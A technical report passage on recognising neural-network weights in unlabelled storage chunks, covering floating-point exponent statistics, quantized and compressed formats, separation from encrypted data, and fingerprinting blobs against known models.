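The last step rules out data that is neither random nor made of weights. Lowercase letters in English text have byte values from 61 to 7A in hexadecimal. As the high byte of a BF16 number, they give positive values between about 10^20 and 10^36. Ordinary 16-bit sound recordings have many samples near zero, with high bytes of 00 or FF. Read as BF16, these samples become numbers below 10^−37, enormous negative numbers or codes that don't represent a number. Both kinds of data have skewed high bytes, but both fail a test that requires plausible magnitudes and a reasonable mix of signs.

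### Other floating-point data

The test is much weaker at distinguishing weights from other arrays of floating-point numbers. Zhu and colleagues prove two general results that explain why. If a distribution has no extreme concentration of values near zero, its exponent probabilities fall at least exponentially below the peak. If its large values become rare at least as fast as a power law, the probabilities also fall at least exponentially above the peak. Very many kinds of data satisfy both conditions, so a narrow, single-peaked exponent histogram is mostly a consequence of how floating-point formats divide up the number line.

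Embeddings are probably the hardest data to distinguish from weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or an image, usually so that a search engine can find similar items. (The embedding table inside a language model is different, and is part of its weights.) A database of 100 million embeddings with 1,024 numbers each takes up 400 GB (Xiao, 2026, *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates*), so these files can be as large as big models. Xiao measured an exponent entropy of 2.6 bits for the output of one embedding model, and found that embeddings generally use 22 to 40 different exponents. Both figures would be equally plausible for weights.

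Activations, the intermediate results that a network computes while it runs, are also similar. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.63 to 3.91 bits in five groups of activations from Nemotron-H-8B, with the lowest figure in a group where 93% of the values are exactly zero. In *LEXI*, Sun, Kanani and colleagues (2026) recorded weights, activations and caches (results that a model keeps for reuse while it generates text) from the small model Jamba-tiny-dev. The exponents had an entropy of about 3 bits at most and took fewer than 32 values. Programs seldom keep activations on disk for long, so scans may not find them often. Training checkpoints are more common and usually include momentum, a running average of recent changes to each weight. In the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained, weights and momentum both eventually fit into a fixed 3.125 bits per exponent. Mistaking momentum for weights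 does little harm because the two are normally in the same checkpoint.

Scientific arrays vary too much for one description. *Floating-Point Data Transformation for Lossless Compression* (2025) compares two compressors on real floating-point datasets and finds that a general-purpose one does well on datasets with low entropy and a specialized one on those with high entropy. This suggests that some arrays have strong byte patterns and others hardly any. Measurements far from zero should be easy to tell from weights. Air temperatures in kelvin, for instance, are all positive, and nearly all lie between 256 and 512, where floating-point numbers share one exponent. Wind components and deviations from an average can be positive or negative, and floating-point audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1 and cluster around zero, so these are likely to be much harder to tell from weights. These predictions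 are inferred from the formats, not from measured error rates.

The histogram gives little evidence in such cases. If the data is Gaussian and the alternative is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, each number contributes 2.630 − 2.545 = 0.085 bits of evidence, based on the figures from Zhu and colleagues. When the alternative is random bytes, each weight contributes about 60 times as much.

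Weights don't always follow one known distribution and embeddings another. If they did, this problem would be manageable, because a BF16 chunk has 131,000 numbers and 0.085 bits from each adds up to some 11,000 bits. But researchers have reported entropies from 2.57 to 3.35 bits for weights, and Xiao's embeddings fall inside that range. More numbers will give the scanner a more precise histogram, but they cannot help if both kinds of data produce histograms of the same shape.

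### Features that could separate weights from other arrays

The number format alone is a useful clue. Fan and colleagues call BF16 the de facto standard for running language models, while Xiao describes FP32 as the native output of all major embedding services and models. Few programs outside machine learning write BF16, so a blob with a clear BF16 pattern probably comes from a neural network, though it may hold activations rather than weights. An FP32 pattern has many more possible sources.

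A scanner could recognize embeddings by their scaling, because most embedding models scale each vector so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The scanner can try common vector sizes, such as 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers, and look for a starting point from which every successive vector has this property. Rows of 1,024 independent Gaussian weights would differ in length (the square root of the sum of squares) by about 2%, whereas FP32 embeddings should differ only by rounding errors. A 256 kB chunk holds 64 FP32 vectors of 1,024 numbers, enough to make an accidental match very unlikely. This test is an inference from the description by Xiao, who used the property to compress embeddings rather than to detect them. It would miss unscaled embeddings, and it could wrongly exclude weights from training methods that keep every row at a fixed length.

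If some columns of a weight matrix have consistently larger values than others, magnitudes will rise and fall with a period equal to the row width. A period of 4,096 or 14,336 values in an unlabelled chunk would fit the large matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. But a BF16 chunk covers only 32 rows at the narrower width and about nine at the wider, so noise could hide a weak pattern. Embeddings and gridded measurements can also be periodic, so the period is more useful for guessing the shape of a weight tensor than for proving that the data contains weights.

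Changes of scale are more specific to models. A model file contains a sequence of tensors, each with its own typical magnitude. In SmolLM-135M, the embedding table is followed by a tensor of 576 numbers that rescales the network's intermediate results, and then by a large matrix. Rescaling weights are usually close to 1, so the exponents should jump upward for 2,304 bytes and then drop again. Similar jumps should recur from layer to layer. A database of embeddings ought to have the same scale throughout, and the scale of a physical measurement will often change gradually.

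Some measurements support the part of this argument about weights. Bravo and colleagues took 48 chunks of 256 kB, the default size in IPFS, from the largest tensors of each of six models. They compared the chunks' exponent histograms using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Depending on the model, between 14.3% and 49.5% of the pairs were closer than 0.05, while others were far apart. Chunks from one model therefore fall into groups with similar histograms. Bravo and colleagues did not make the same comparison for scientific data or embeddings, so whether the groups distinguish a model from other arrays remains a guess. A scanner also needs many chunks to detect the groups. A Llama matrix that fills 448 chunks has boundaries only at its two ends, so a chunk from the interior contains no change of scale.

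Smoothness should help distinguish audio and many physical measurements from weights. A 440 Hz tone recorded at 48,000 samples per second keeps the same sign for about 55 samples at a time. Neighbouring weights have nearly independent exponents, as shown by the small savings from coding them in pairs, and their signs should change about half the time. Counting sign changes would identify most music and speech in a fraction of a second, though noisy recordings could be mistaken for weights. Embeddings would be too, since neighbouring values in a vector have no particular reason to be similar.

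A scanner could combine these features into one score or use a classifier trained on them. Either method would need testing on a large collection of scientific arrays, audio and embeddings.

### A simpler check on Apple's models

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, ran a much cruder test on real files. They collected 1,137 items from system software and two devices, all in CoreML, Apple's format for models that run on its devices. These items contained 687 blobs of stored parameters. Their program sampled up to 64 kB of each blob and read up to 4,096 FP32 values at each of seven starting positions, to allow for headers of different lengths. It accepted the blob as raw FP32 if at least 95% of the values were finite and their standard deviation was below one million.

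| Result | Blobs |
|---|---|
| Accepted as raw FP32 | 281 |
| Identified as FP16 | 3 |
| Too small to check (under 64 bytes) | 37 |
| Not recognizable to the scan | 366 |
| **Total** | **687** |

The researchers note that in 43 of the 281 blobs they accepted, the only samples that passed had zero variance, meaning that every value was the same. These blobs account for 192 of the 370 MB accepted, or 52%. Requiring some variation reduces the count to 238. The 43 blobs may well contain real weights after a constant stretch, and 13 of them belong to a model that detects Siri's wake word. Samples from further inside each blob would probably have shown whether it contains real weights.

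Encrypted data fails the check because its standard deviation is far too large. It easily meets the first condition, since only one exponent in 256 marks a value as infinite or invalid, which leaves about 99.6% of the values in random bytes finite. However, about 40% of random FP32 values exceed 67 million in magnitude, and the largest of 4,096 will normally be above 10^38. Their standard deviation is around 10^37, some 31 orders of magnitude over the limit. English text also fails because its letters produce huge numbers when read as FP32 values.

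All-zero data passes both conditions, since zero is finite and the standard deviation is 0, so the zero-filled example file in Hugging Face's documentation would pass. Any array of non-negative 32-bit integers below about 1.2 billion will also pass, because their bit patterns all represent FP32 numbers under one million. For example, the integer 1,000 read as FP32 is about 1.4 × 10^−42. BF16 weights can pass as well, since each pair of them reads as one FP32 number of an ordinary size.

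These weaknesses had a limited effect on the study because the researchers already knew that the files belonged to models. They needed to find out how the parameters were stored, and they read many of the 366 unrecognized blobs with programs written for the specific formats. Some of those blobs hold decision trees, a different kind of machine-learning model, so the 366 should not be counted as missed neural networks. The researchers did not run the check on files unrelated to machine learning, so their results don't include a false positive rate. On a general storage network, the check would flag zero-filled disk space and every suitable table of integers.

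Requiring some variation would remove the zeros but not the integers. Checking the exponent histogram removes both, because zeros and all integers below about 8.4 million have an exponent field of 0 when read as FP32, while the exponent fields of the weights measured in Nemotron-H-8B peak at 119 and 120.

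## Quantized and compressed weights

BF16 stores each weight's exponent in eight bits, but the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. A scanner relies on the remaining 5.4 bits of redundancy as evidence. Quantization and lossless compression both shrink files by removing this kind of redundancy, so they also weaken the signature. The original weights can be recovered exactly after lossless compression, but not after quantization, which rounds them.

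Quantized weights look more like random bytes than BF16 weights do, but the common formats insert scale factors at fixed intervals, which creates a regular pattern. Good lossless compression adds much less regularity, and some of its output is hard to tell from encrypted data.

### Two block layouts

GGUF files mostly store quantized weights in blocks, and every block in a tensor has the same length. In the 8-bit format Q8_0, according to *Module quant_std*, the documentation of a software library that reads these files, a block holds 32 weights in 34 bytes:

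| Offset in block | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Scale *d*, an FP16 number |
| 2–33 | 32 signed integers *q*, one byte each |

The software recovers each weight as *d* × *q*. Storage comes to 34 × 8 / 32 = 8.5 bits per weight.

Q4_K, a widely used 4-bit format, has two levels of scaling. Modular's *block_Q4_K* lists the same fields as the C code in ggml. A block holds 256 weights in 144 bytes:

| Offset in block | Contents |
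|---|---|
| 0–1 | Overall scale *d*, FP16 |
| 2–3 | Overall minimum *dmin*, FP16 |
| 4–15 | 8 scales *s* and 8 minimums *m*, 6 bits each |
| 16–143 | 256 values *q*, 4 bits each, two to a byte |

The 256 weights form eight groups of 32, and each group has its own *s* and *m*. A weight is

*d* × *s* × *q* − *dmin* × *m*

The documentation of C-Kernel-Engine warns that adding the second term instead of subtracting it is a common bug. A scanner with the same bug would decode blocks into weights that are not centred on zero.

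The GGUF header gives a type code for each tensor (8 for Q8_0 and 12 for Q4_K in ggml's list), so a detector needs to recognize the quantized layouts only when the header is missing, as it is in chunks from the middle of a file. A single 4,096 by 14,336 matrix fills 238 IPFS chunks of 256 kB in Q8_0 and 126 in Q4_K. The header normally includes the model's vocabulary and can span many chunks, but these are all at the start of the file.

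### How the bytes of a block behave

The largest of 32 Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically has a magnitude of about 0.046. Quantizing software usually chooses the scale so that this weight becomes 127 or −127, which makes the scale 0.046 / 127, or about 0.00036. In FP16, 0.00036 is 0D E6 in hexadecimal, stored low byte first as E6 0D.

The next block's scale will be similar, since the largest of 32 weights doesn't vary much from block to block. For these weights, about 98% of blocks have a scale whose high byte is 0C, 0D, 0E, 0F or 10. The entropy of that byte is about 2.2 bits.

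The 32 value bytes are much closer to random. They follow a bell curve stretched to fill the range from −127 to 127, and by a rough calculation their entropy is 7.7 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. Each value byte therefore adds only 0.3 bits of evidence, and the scale's high byte adds 5.8. A whole block adds about 16 bits, compared with about 170 for the same 32 weights in BF16.

The choice of scale also leaves a trace. If the weight largest in magnitude in each block becomes 127 or −127, every block that isn't all zeros contains the byte 7F or 81, and no block contains 80 (−128). About 20% of random 32-byte sequences would meet both conditions. Thirty consecutive blocks, about 1 kB of data, would all meet them by chance less than once in 10^21 tries. This check fails on files from software that chooses scales by another rule, so a scanner should count a pass as evidence of weights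 and ignore a failure.

### Finding the stride

A scanner can find the block length and the start of the first block in an unlabelled chunk by trying every length from 2 to about 300 bytes. For each candidate length *L*, it groups the bytes by their offset modulo *L*, so that bytes 0, *L*, 2*L* and so on go into the first group, and then calculates the entropy of each group.

With Q8_0 data and *L* = 34, the high bytes of all the scales fall into one group. That group has an entropy of about 2.2 bits, while the groups of value bytes have about 7.7. With *L* = 33, the scale shifts by one position from each block to the next, so its bytes spread evenly over all 33 groups and no group stands out. The position of the low-entropy group also shows where the blocks begin, one byte earlier. The scanner has to find the block start separately for every chunk because 34 doesn't divide the chunk size,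 so each chunk starts four bytes further into a block than the last.

For a 256 kB chunk, the whole search takes about 80 million byte operations, or well under a second on an ordinary computer. However, longer candidate lengths leave fewer bytes in each group, and a small sample has a lower measured entropy than the data it came from. At *L* = 300, each group has about 874 bytes, and that many random bytes have a measured entropy of about 7.8 bits rather than 8. The scanner should therefore compare the groups for each candidate length with each other, not with a fixed threshold.

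Multiples of the true block length also give the full effect. Q8_0 data tested at *L* = 68, twice its true length, has two low groups instead of one. The 4-bit format Q4_0 could therefore be mistaken for Q4_K, because it packs 32 weights into 18 bytes and Q4_K's block length, 144 bytes, is eight times that. Q4_0 data tested at *L* = 144 would have low groups at eight evenly spaced positions, whereas in real Q4_K data the regular bytes are all in the first 16 positions of the block. Taking the shortest length that gives the full effect avoids the error.

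| Format | Weights per block | Block length (bytes) | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 32 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Q8_0 | 32 | 34 | 8.5 |
| Q4_K | 256 | 144 | 4.5 |
| Q5_K | 256 | 176 | 5.5 |
| Q6_K | 256 | 210 | 6.6 |

A fixed stride shows only that the data consists of records of equal length, which is also true of database tables, sensor logs and multichannel sound recordings. The scanner should therefore decode the blocks and check that the scales have similar magnitudes and that the recovered weights form a bell curve around zero. In Q8_0 the scales should also be positive, but Q4_0 and Q6_K allow negative ones, so a scanner that required positive scales in every format would reject genuine weights.

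Data that passes this check can be identified more specifically than a BF16 chunk. The exponent histogram of BF16 weights resembles those of embeddings and many scientific measurements, but few programs outside the llama.cpp family have reason to write 34-byte blocks that start with an FP16 scale. Quantization can therefore make weights easier to distinguish from other arrays, even though it also makes them look more like random bytes.

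Some other quantization formats store the scales in a separate tensor. A chunk from the middle of the value tensor then has no scales repeating at a fixed stride, so the scanner can use only the shape of the value histogram. For 4-bit values this is weak evidence, because in a Gaussian model of the weights their entropy is about 3.8 bits, close to the 4 bits of uniformly random data.

### FP8

FP8 keeps the floating-point layout but stores each number in one byte, usually with 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Very large models use it, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. A 4-bit exponent has only 16 possible values, which leaves less room for redundancy than in BF16.

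How much waste is left is the subject of work by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*. Their theory starts from the claim that random noise in training pushes weights towards α-stable distributions, a family of bell-shaped curves in which a smaller α means heavier tails and α = 2 is the Gaussian. They then derive that the exponent *k*, counted from its most common value, has the probability

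P(k) = (1 − q) / (1 + q) × q^|k|, with q = 2^(−α)

and that its entropy *H* satisfies

α / (1 + 2^(−α)) ≤ H ≤ α / (1 − 2^(−α))

For α = 2 the bounds are 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 bits and 2 / 0.75 = 2.67 bits. The exact figure for a Gaussian, 2.545 bits, lies between them.

However, the derivation is not reliable. For a Gaussian, the formula makes the probabilities fall by a factor of four at each step on both sides of the peak, which gives an entropy of 1.80 bits. The true probabilities only halve at each step below the peak. The upper bound also fails for heavier tails. At α = 1, the formula's own probabilities have an entropy of 2.92 bits, which exceeds the bound of 2. The theory explains roughly why exponents concentrate, but a scanner should take its reference histogram from measurements.

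Those measurements put the exponent entropy at about 2 to 3 bits in most layers of the models that Yang and colleagues examined. They also built a compressor, ECF8, which replaces FP8 exponents with a shorter code and leaves the sign and mantissa alone. Its savings indicate how much evidence is available. On five language models it saved between 9.8% and 14.8% of memory, which is 0.8 to 1.2 bits per weight. On four models that generate images or video, it saved between 14.1% and 26.9%, or up to 2.2 bits. (Some of these percentages don't quite match the sizes given beside them. The video model with the 26.9% saving shrank from 30.49 to 21.85 GB, which is 28.3%.)

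A bit per weight is still enough, since a 256 kB chunk holds 262,144 FP8 weights. FP8 is also simpler to test than BF16 because every byte is one complete number, so the scanner doesn't need to try different starting positions. The sign provides another check, because two bytes that differ only in the top bit represent the same magnitude with opposite signs and should be about equally common. English text fails this check because ordinary letters and punctuation never set the top bit.

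### Lossless compression of BF16 weights

DFloat11, the compressor that Zhang and colleagues built after measuring exponent entropy, applies the same idea to BF16. It counts how often each exponent occurs in the model's large matrices and builds a Huffman code, which gives short bit patterns to common exponents and long ones to rare exponents. It stores these patterns consecutively in one array and each weight's sign and mantissa, eight bits in total, unchanged in another. This shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from 811.71 to 551.22 GB (68% of its original size) and an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.06 to 11.23 GB (70%). Zhang and colleagues have published models in this form, so a scanner may find such files even when nobody has tried to hide the weights.

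ZipNN, an earlier compressor, is designed for storage and transfer. According to Bravo and colleagues, it reorders the bits and bytes, cuts the data into small pieces, and builds a separate Huffman code for each piece. It stores a piece unchanged when coding wouldn't help. Any method that shortens only the exponents has about the same limit, 66% of the original size, because the sign and mantissa take 8 bits and the exponent takes 2.6, for a total of 10.6 bits out of the original 16.

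A good code produces output that looks random. Suppose a field has four values with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. The first bit is 0 half the time. If it is 1, the second bit is 0 half the time, and likewise for the third. Every bit in the output is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it, even though the original field was heavily skewed. If a bit were predictable, a better code could make the output shorter.

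The probabilities of real exponents aren't exact powers of 1/2, so Huffman coding leaves a little redundancy. For the Gaussian exponents, a Huffman code averages 2.58 bits against an entropy of 2.545. The first bit of each code separates the two most common exponents from the rest, and it takes one value 57% of the time. A scanner can't easily use the excess of 0.04 bits per weight, because codes vary in length and it doesn't know where each one starts. More refined methods, such as arithmetic coding, can remove nearly all of the excess.

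### What the compressor leaves behind

The sign and mantissa array, which makes up nearly three quarters of a DFloat11 file, is the easier part to recognize. Mantissas are almost uniform, but small ones are somewhat more common than large ones. This is the binary version of Benford's law, the observation that numbers in many real-world lists begin with 1 far more often than with 9. If mantissas follow the law exactly, field value 0 is about twice as common as field value 127, and the 7-bit field has an entropy of 6.971 bits, which matches the measurement by Bravo and colleagues.

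With the sign as the top bit, the byte histogram slopes down by half from 00 to 7F, jumps back up at 80, and slopes down again to FF. A chi-square test can detect the slope. It compares the number of times each byte value occurs, *N_i*, with the number expected in random data, *E*, which is the sample length divided by 256:

χ² = Σ (N_i − E)² / E

Random data gives an average of 255 with a standard deviation of about 23. If the mantissas follow Benford's law, the average rises with the length of the sample:

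| Sample | Expected χ² | Standard deviations above random |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 276 | 0.9 |
| 2 kB | 338 | 3.7 |
| 8 kB | 588 | 15 |
| 256 kB (one chunk) | 10,900 | 470 |

A 512-byte sample is too small to distinguish the bytes from ciphertext, but a full chunk does so conclusively. However, the slope is typical of floating-point numbers in general, so wind speeds and embeddings should have it too. After compression, the scanner can therefore recognize an array of mantissas but cannot determine whether they came from a neural network.

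The table needed to decode the exponents can supply the missing part, because it approximates the exponent histogram. An exponent with a 2-bit code has a probability of about 1/4, and one with a 5-bit code about 1/32. DFloat11's table of code lengths has 256 entries, most of them for exponents that never occur. A scanner that finds this table can check whether the short codes belong to a few consecutive exponents in a plausible range, much as it would with uncompressed weights.

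DFloat11 also stores a list of positions so that a graphics processor can decode many parts of the file at once. Each entry is a 32-bit integer equal to the number of weights before a given block of the coded stream. The integers rise at an almost constant rate, which is easy to notice. NeuralZip, a compressor by Bravo and colleagues, records lengths, code numbers and the layout of the tensors in its archive.

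These structures take up a tiny part of the file, and most chunks contain none of them. A scanner with the complete file can do better by identifying the compression format and decompressing the data. Because the compression is lossless, this restores the full BF16 signature.

The next table compares the formats by how much evidence, in bits, a likelihood-ratio test with a well-chosen reference gives against the data being random bytes. Random data would reach a score of 40 bits less than once in a trillion attempts.

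| Storage | Evidence per weight (bits) | Weights needed for 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.4 | 8 |
| FP8, language models | 0.8–1.2 | 34–51 |
| Q8_0 | About 0.5 | About 80 |
| Q4_K | About 0.2 | About 200 |
| Compressed BF16, sign and mantissa bytes only | 0.03 | About 1,400 |

The figures for Q8_0, Q4_K and compressed BF16 are calculated for idealized weights, so real files will differ somewhat. Even the last row needs less than 1% of a chunk. The table leaves out the coded exponents because the amount of evidence in them depends on how good the code is.

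### Telling compressed data from encrypted data

Distinguishing those coded exponents from encrypted data is an old problem in digital forensics, where investigators often recover fragments of files from damaged disks and want to know which are encrypted. Entropy is not enough to identify them. *ENCOD* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) measured fragments of 2,048 bytes and found that the entropy ranges of zip, rar, JPEG and MP3 data all overlapped with that of encrypted data. Some forensic tools label such fragments "compressed or encrypted".

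The EnCoD classifier uses a small neural network whose input is a 256-number histogram of the byte values in a fragment. The network can learn the shape that each format's histogram tends to have, whereas a chi-square test loses that shape by reducing the histogram to one number. One version of the network separates a single known format from encrypted data, and another picks from a list of formats.

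*Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2020 study, covers 16 types of data: text encrypted with AES, the standard cipher; five general compression formats (zip, gzip, rar, bz2 and xz); five video formats; PNG; JPEG; MP3; PDF; and Microsoft Office files. Accuracy at separating compressed from encrypted fragments was about 82% for 512 bytes and about 92% for 8 kB. In the 2020 study, which covered fewer formats, accuracy for 512 bytes was 86%, so the average depends considerably on which formats are tested.

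EnCoD did better than the older methods on most formats. HEDGE, which combines several randomness tests, was about 10 percentage points behind. A standard suite of tests for random number generators from NIST, the US standards institute, came close only on 8 kB fragments. EnCoD's network took about half a millisecond per fragment, while the NIST suite took 100 milliseconds.

The headline figures leave out xz, but the xz results are the most informative part of the study for someone scanning for compressed weights. On xz fragments of up to 2 kB, every method was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. At 8 kB, EnCoD reached about 70%. The compression method in xz removes more redundancy than the one in zip, and De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the failure to output that is extremely close to uniform. They suspect that any classifier using only byte frequencies can reach only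 a limited accuracy, and they advise against using one as the only basis for an automatic decision.

An IPFS chunk is 32 times as long as the largest fragments in these experiments, which should help wherever the histogram has any skew. But a single chunk may still be too short. MovieStealer, an earlier tool that used a chi-square test to tell encrypted video from compressed video, needed 800 kB, or more than three chunks, to identify random data reliably.

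These results date from 2020 and 2021, and the 16 types do not include model weights, whether compressed or uncompressed. The zip and xz fragments came from Wikipedia articles, and coded exponents will have a different byte histogram. A classifier with EnCoD's design might do well on coded exponents if it were trained on examples, particularly for Huffman codes, which leave some skew. NeuZip, another compressor that Bravo and colleagues describe, encodes BF16 exponents with asymmetric numeral systems, which compress closer to the theoretical limit than Huffman coding and so should leave less skew for the classifier to detect.

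Without such training, the version of EnCoD that names formats would have to assign coded exponents to one of the types it knows. If it chose zip, it would correctly identify the data as compressed, but the scanner would have no indication of a neural network. If it chose encryption, the scanner might stop trying to decompress the data.

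## Matching a blob to a known model

Weights found on Hugging Face nearly always belong to a public base model or a fine-tuned version of one, meaning a copy trained further for a particular purpose. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) classed 99.6% of the hub's language models in early 2025 as fine-tuned. These took up 3,243 TB, while the remaining 1,600 or so base models took up only about 26 TB, so a large storage provider could keep a copy of every base model to compare with the weights it finds. Other networks may hold a different mix, but anyone who stores weights is more likely to have downloaded them than to have trained a model from scratch.

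A match is also stronger evidence than an exponent histogram, because embeddings or wind measurements won't contain the same numbers as a model in the same order.

### Identical copies

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. The scanner hashes every file in a reference collection once, then hashes the blob and checks for a match. On Hugging Face, 1.18 million of 5.69 million model files (21%) were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded a popular model again without changing it. The duplicates accounted for only 8% of the bytes, so they were smaller on average than the other files.

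A file hash fails if a single byte differs, even in the header. As *TensorDex* (2026) explains, that one byte hides everything the two files still have in common. Hashing each tensor separately, using the positions given in the header, avoids this. Wang and colleagues compared several levels of hashing on a random sample of 1,742 models, about 20 TB in all:

| What the software hashes | Unique hashes | Average size | Repeated data found |
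|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 5,683 | 3,717 MB | 3.8% |
| Layers | 63,878 | 306 MB | 7.5% |
| Tensors | 452,109 | 41.6 MB | 11.1% |
| Chunks | 221,818,920 | 0.085 MB | 12.1% |

Tensor hashes look like the best choice for a scanner who has the header. At 32 bytes each, they take up 14 MB for the whole sample, compared with 7 GB for the chunk hashes. Chunk hashes find slightly more matches, mainly in embedding tables, because adding words to a model's vocabulary changes the table's tensor hash but leaves most of its rows the same.

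All four percentages are low, probably because fine-tuning changes at least a few numbers in most tensors. Hashes identify unmodified copies and models with some unchanged tensors, but they miss most fine-tuned versions.

### Content identifiers

An IPFS content identifier is also a hash, so someone who sees only addresses, such as the operator of an index server, can use it to recognize a known model. The scanner runs the reference file through the IPFS software and looks for the resulting identifiers in the traffic. The SHA-256 hash of the whole file won't match, because IPFS computes the root identifier by hashing a list of chunks.

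The match fails if the uploader chose a different chunk size or if the header has a different length. Suppose two files hold the same tensors, but one header is 8 bytes longer because somebody added a note to the metadata. Every later chunk of that file starts 8 bytes earlier in the tensor data, so all of the identifiers are different.

Content-defined chunking, which Hugging Face uses, avoids this problem by choosing each boundary from the bytes around it. After an insertion, the boundaries soon fall at the same places in the data again. (The chunk lengths then depend on the content as well, which can give away a known file even after encryption.)

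A scanner who can read a chunk and has the reference files doesn't need the boundaries to match. Synchronization tools such as rsync solve a similar problem by hashing one copy in fixed-size blocks, then sliding a window of the same size along the other copy and checking its hash at every byte. With 4,096-byte blocks, a 16 GB reference model needs about 3.9 million hashes. A 256 kB chunk from an identical model contains at least 63 whole blocks wherever it starts, and only one of them has to match.

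### Counting the bits that differ

For fine-tuned versions, the scanner needs a measure of similarity. Wang and colleagues propose the bit distance, which is the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(w_i, ŵ_i)

Here *w_i* and *ŵ_i* are the *i*-th weights of the two models, *n* is the number of weights, and *H* counts the positions at which their bits differ. For four BF16 weights, the calculation could look like this:

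| Model A | Model B | Bits in A | Bits in B | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02002 | 0.02014 | 0 01111001 0100100 | 0 01111001 0100101 | 1 |
| 0.02039 | 0.02051 | 0 01111001 0100111 | 0 01111001 0101000 | 4 |
| 0.01556 | 0.01563 | 0 01111000 1111111 | 0 01111001 0000000 | 8 |
| −0.01001 | −0.01001 | 1 01111000 0100100 | 1 01111000 0100100 | 0 |

The distance is 13/4 = 3.25. Three of the weights changed by the smallest step that BF16 allows, yet they contribute 1, 4 and 8 bits, so the measure is crude for a single weight and useful only as an average over many.

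Two random 16-bit numbers differ in 8 bits on average, but unrelated weights should differ in about 6. The sign and the seven mantissa bits each differ half the time, which adds 4 bits, and the lower exponent bits add nearly 2. The upper exponent bits add almost nothing because they are the same for nearly all small numbers.

Wang and colleagues compared 311 models from four families (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and found that pairs from different families generally had bit distances above 6. Within a family, most of the differences were in the low mantissa bits, and the sign almost never changed. A bit distance threshold of 4 correctly classified whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time.

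The range for related models is less certain. The researchers estimated it by simulating Gaussian weights with Gaussian changes, and give it as 3.5 to 6 in one place and 1.5 to 6 in another. Neither lower limit can be right in general, because their simulated changes start at zero and an unchanged model has a distance of 0. The test would miss a heavily modified model with a distance near 6, because the threshold is 4. They set it that low because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they count as separate families, are only about that far apart. Separating those two matters less for a scanner, which could probably use a threshold of 5.

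The scanner needs very little data if the weights are aligned. For unrelated BF16 models, the distance should vary by only about 0.005 from one 256 kB chunk to another. Aligning the weights is harder. Many safetensors files list tensors alphabetically instead of in the base model's order, so the scanner has to pair them by name and shape. For a stray chunk, it has to try many positions in the reference model.

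The two models also have to use the same number format. A Q4_K file can't be compared bit by bit with the BF16 original, but the scanner could quantize the original with the same software and compare the result with the file.

*ZipLLM* (2026), a system from Wang's team, uses the bit distance to save space. It finds the base model closest to a fine-tuned one, stores only the bits that differ, and compresses them. Together with tensor hashing, this cut the size of the 1,742-model sample by 49.5%. Someone scanning the disks of such a system would find compressed differences without the usual exponent pattern. The operator could still match each file to a known model, because the system records its base model.

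### Fingerprints from singular values

Bit distance stops working if the weights are in a different order. Rearranging the units inside a network layer leaves the model's output unchanged as long as the neighbouring matrices change to match. A fingerprint that still works after reordering has to use a matrix property that doesn't depend on the order of the rows and columns.

Singular values have this property. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Any matrix *M* can be written as

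M = U Σ Vᵀ

where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect, and Σ contains the singular values. Reordering the rows multiplies *M* on the left by a permutation matrix *P*, and reordering the columns multiplies it on the right by another, *Q*:

P M Q = (P U) Σ (Vᵀ Q)

A permutation matrix is a rotation or reflection, so *PU* and *VᵀQ* still only rotate or reflect, and Σ stays the same. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches space by factors of 3 and 1, and swapping its rows doesn't change those factors.

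Small changes to the weights also have a limited effect, because adding a matrix of changes to *M* shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of that matrix. Fingerprints of this kind therefore have a good chance of surviving fine-tuning and rounding.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) takes its fingerprint from attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words affect the next one. In each of the first eight layers, it multiplies two attention matrices in two different ways. It keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues (a related property of square matrices) of the other. The scaled values from all eight layers form a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

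He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use a much smaller fingerprint. They take the gate matrix of each layer, which controls how much of each intermediate result passes through, and divide its largest singular values by their sum to get shares *p_i*. They then calculate

f = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If *k* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, *f* equals *k*, so *f* can be read as the number of directions that matter. Averaging *f* within each of eight groups of layers gives a list of eight numbers per model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists, which ranges from 0 to 1.

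| Comparison | SELF distance (match below 24) | He and colleagues' similarity (match from 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or chat tuning | 0.6–0.8 | 0.996–1.000 |
| Extensive training on code or mathematics | 12.7–21.0 | 0.973–0.986 |
| Quantization to 4 or 8 bits | 0.004–0.016 | 0.911–0.926 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 2.8–23.3 | 0.920–1.000 |
| Unrelated models | 34.5–118.0 | 0.000–0.229 |

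The quantization results need checking, because rounding to 4 bits should alter a model more than rounding to 8 bits. In SELF, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model are exactly the same distance from the original, and in the test by He and colleagues the 8-bit version is further away than the 4-bit one.

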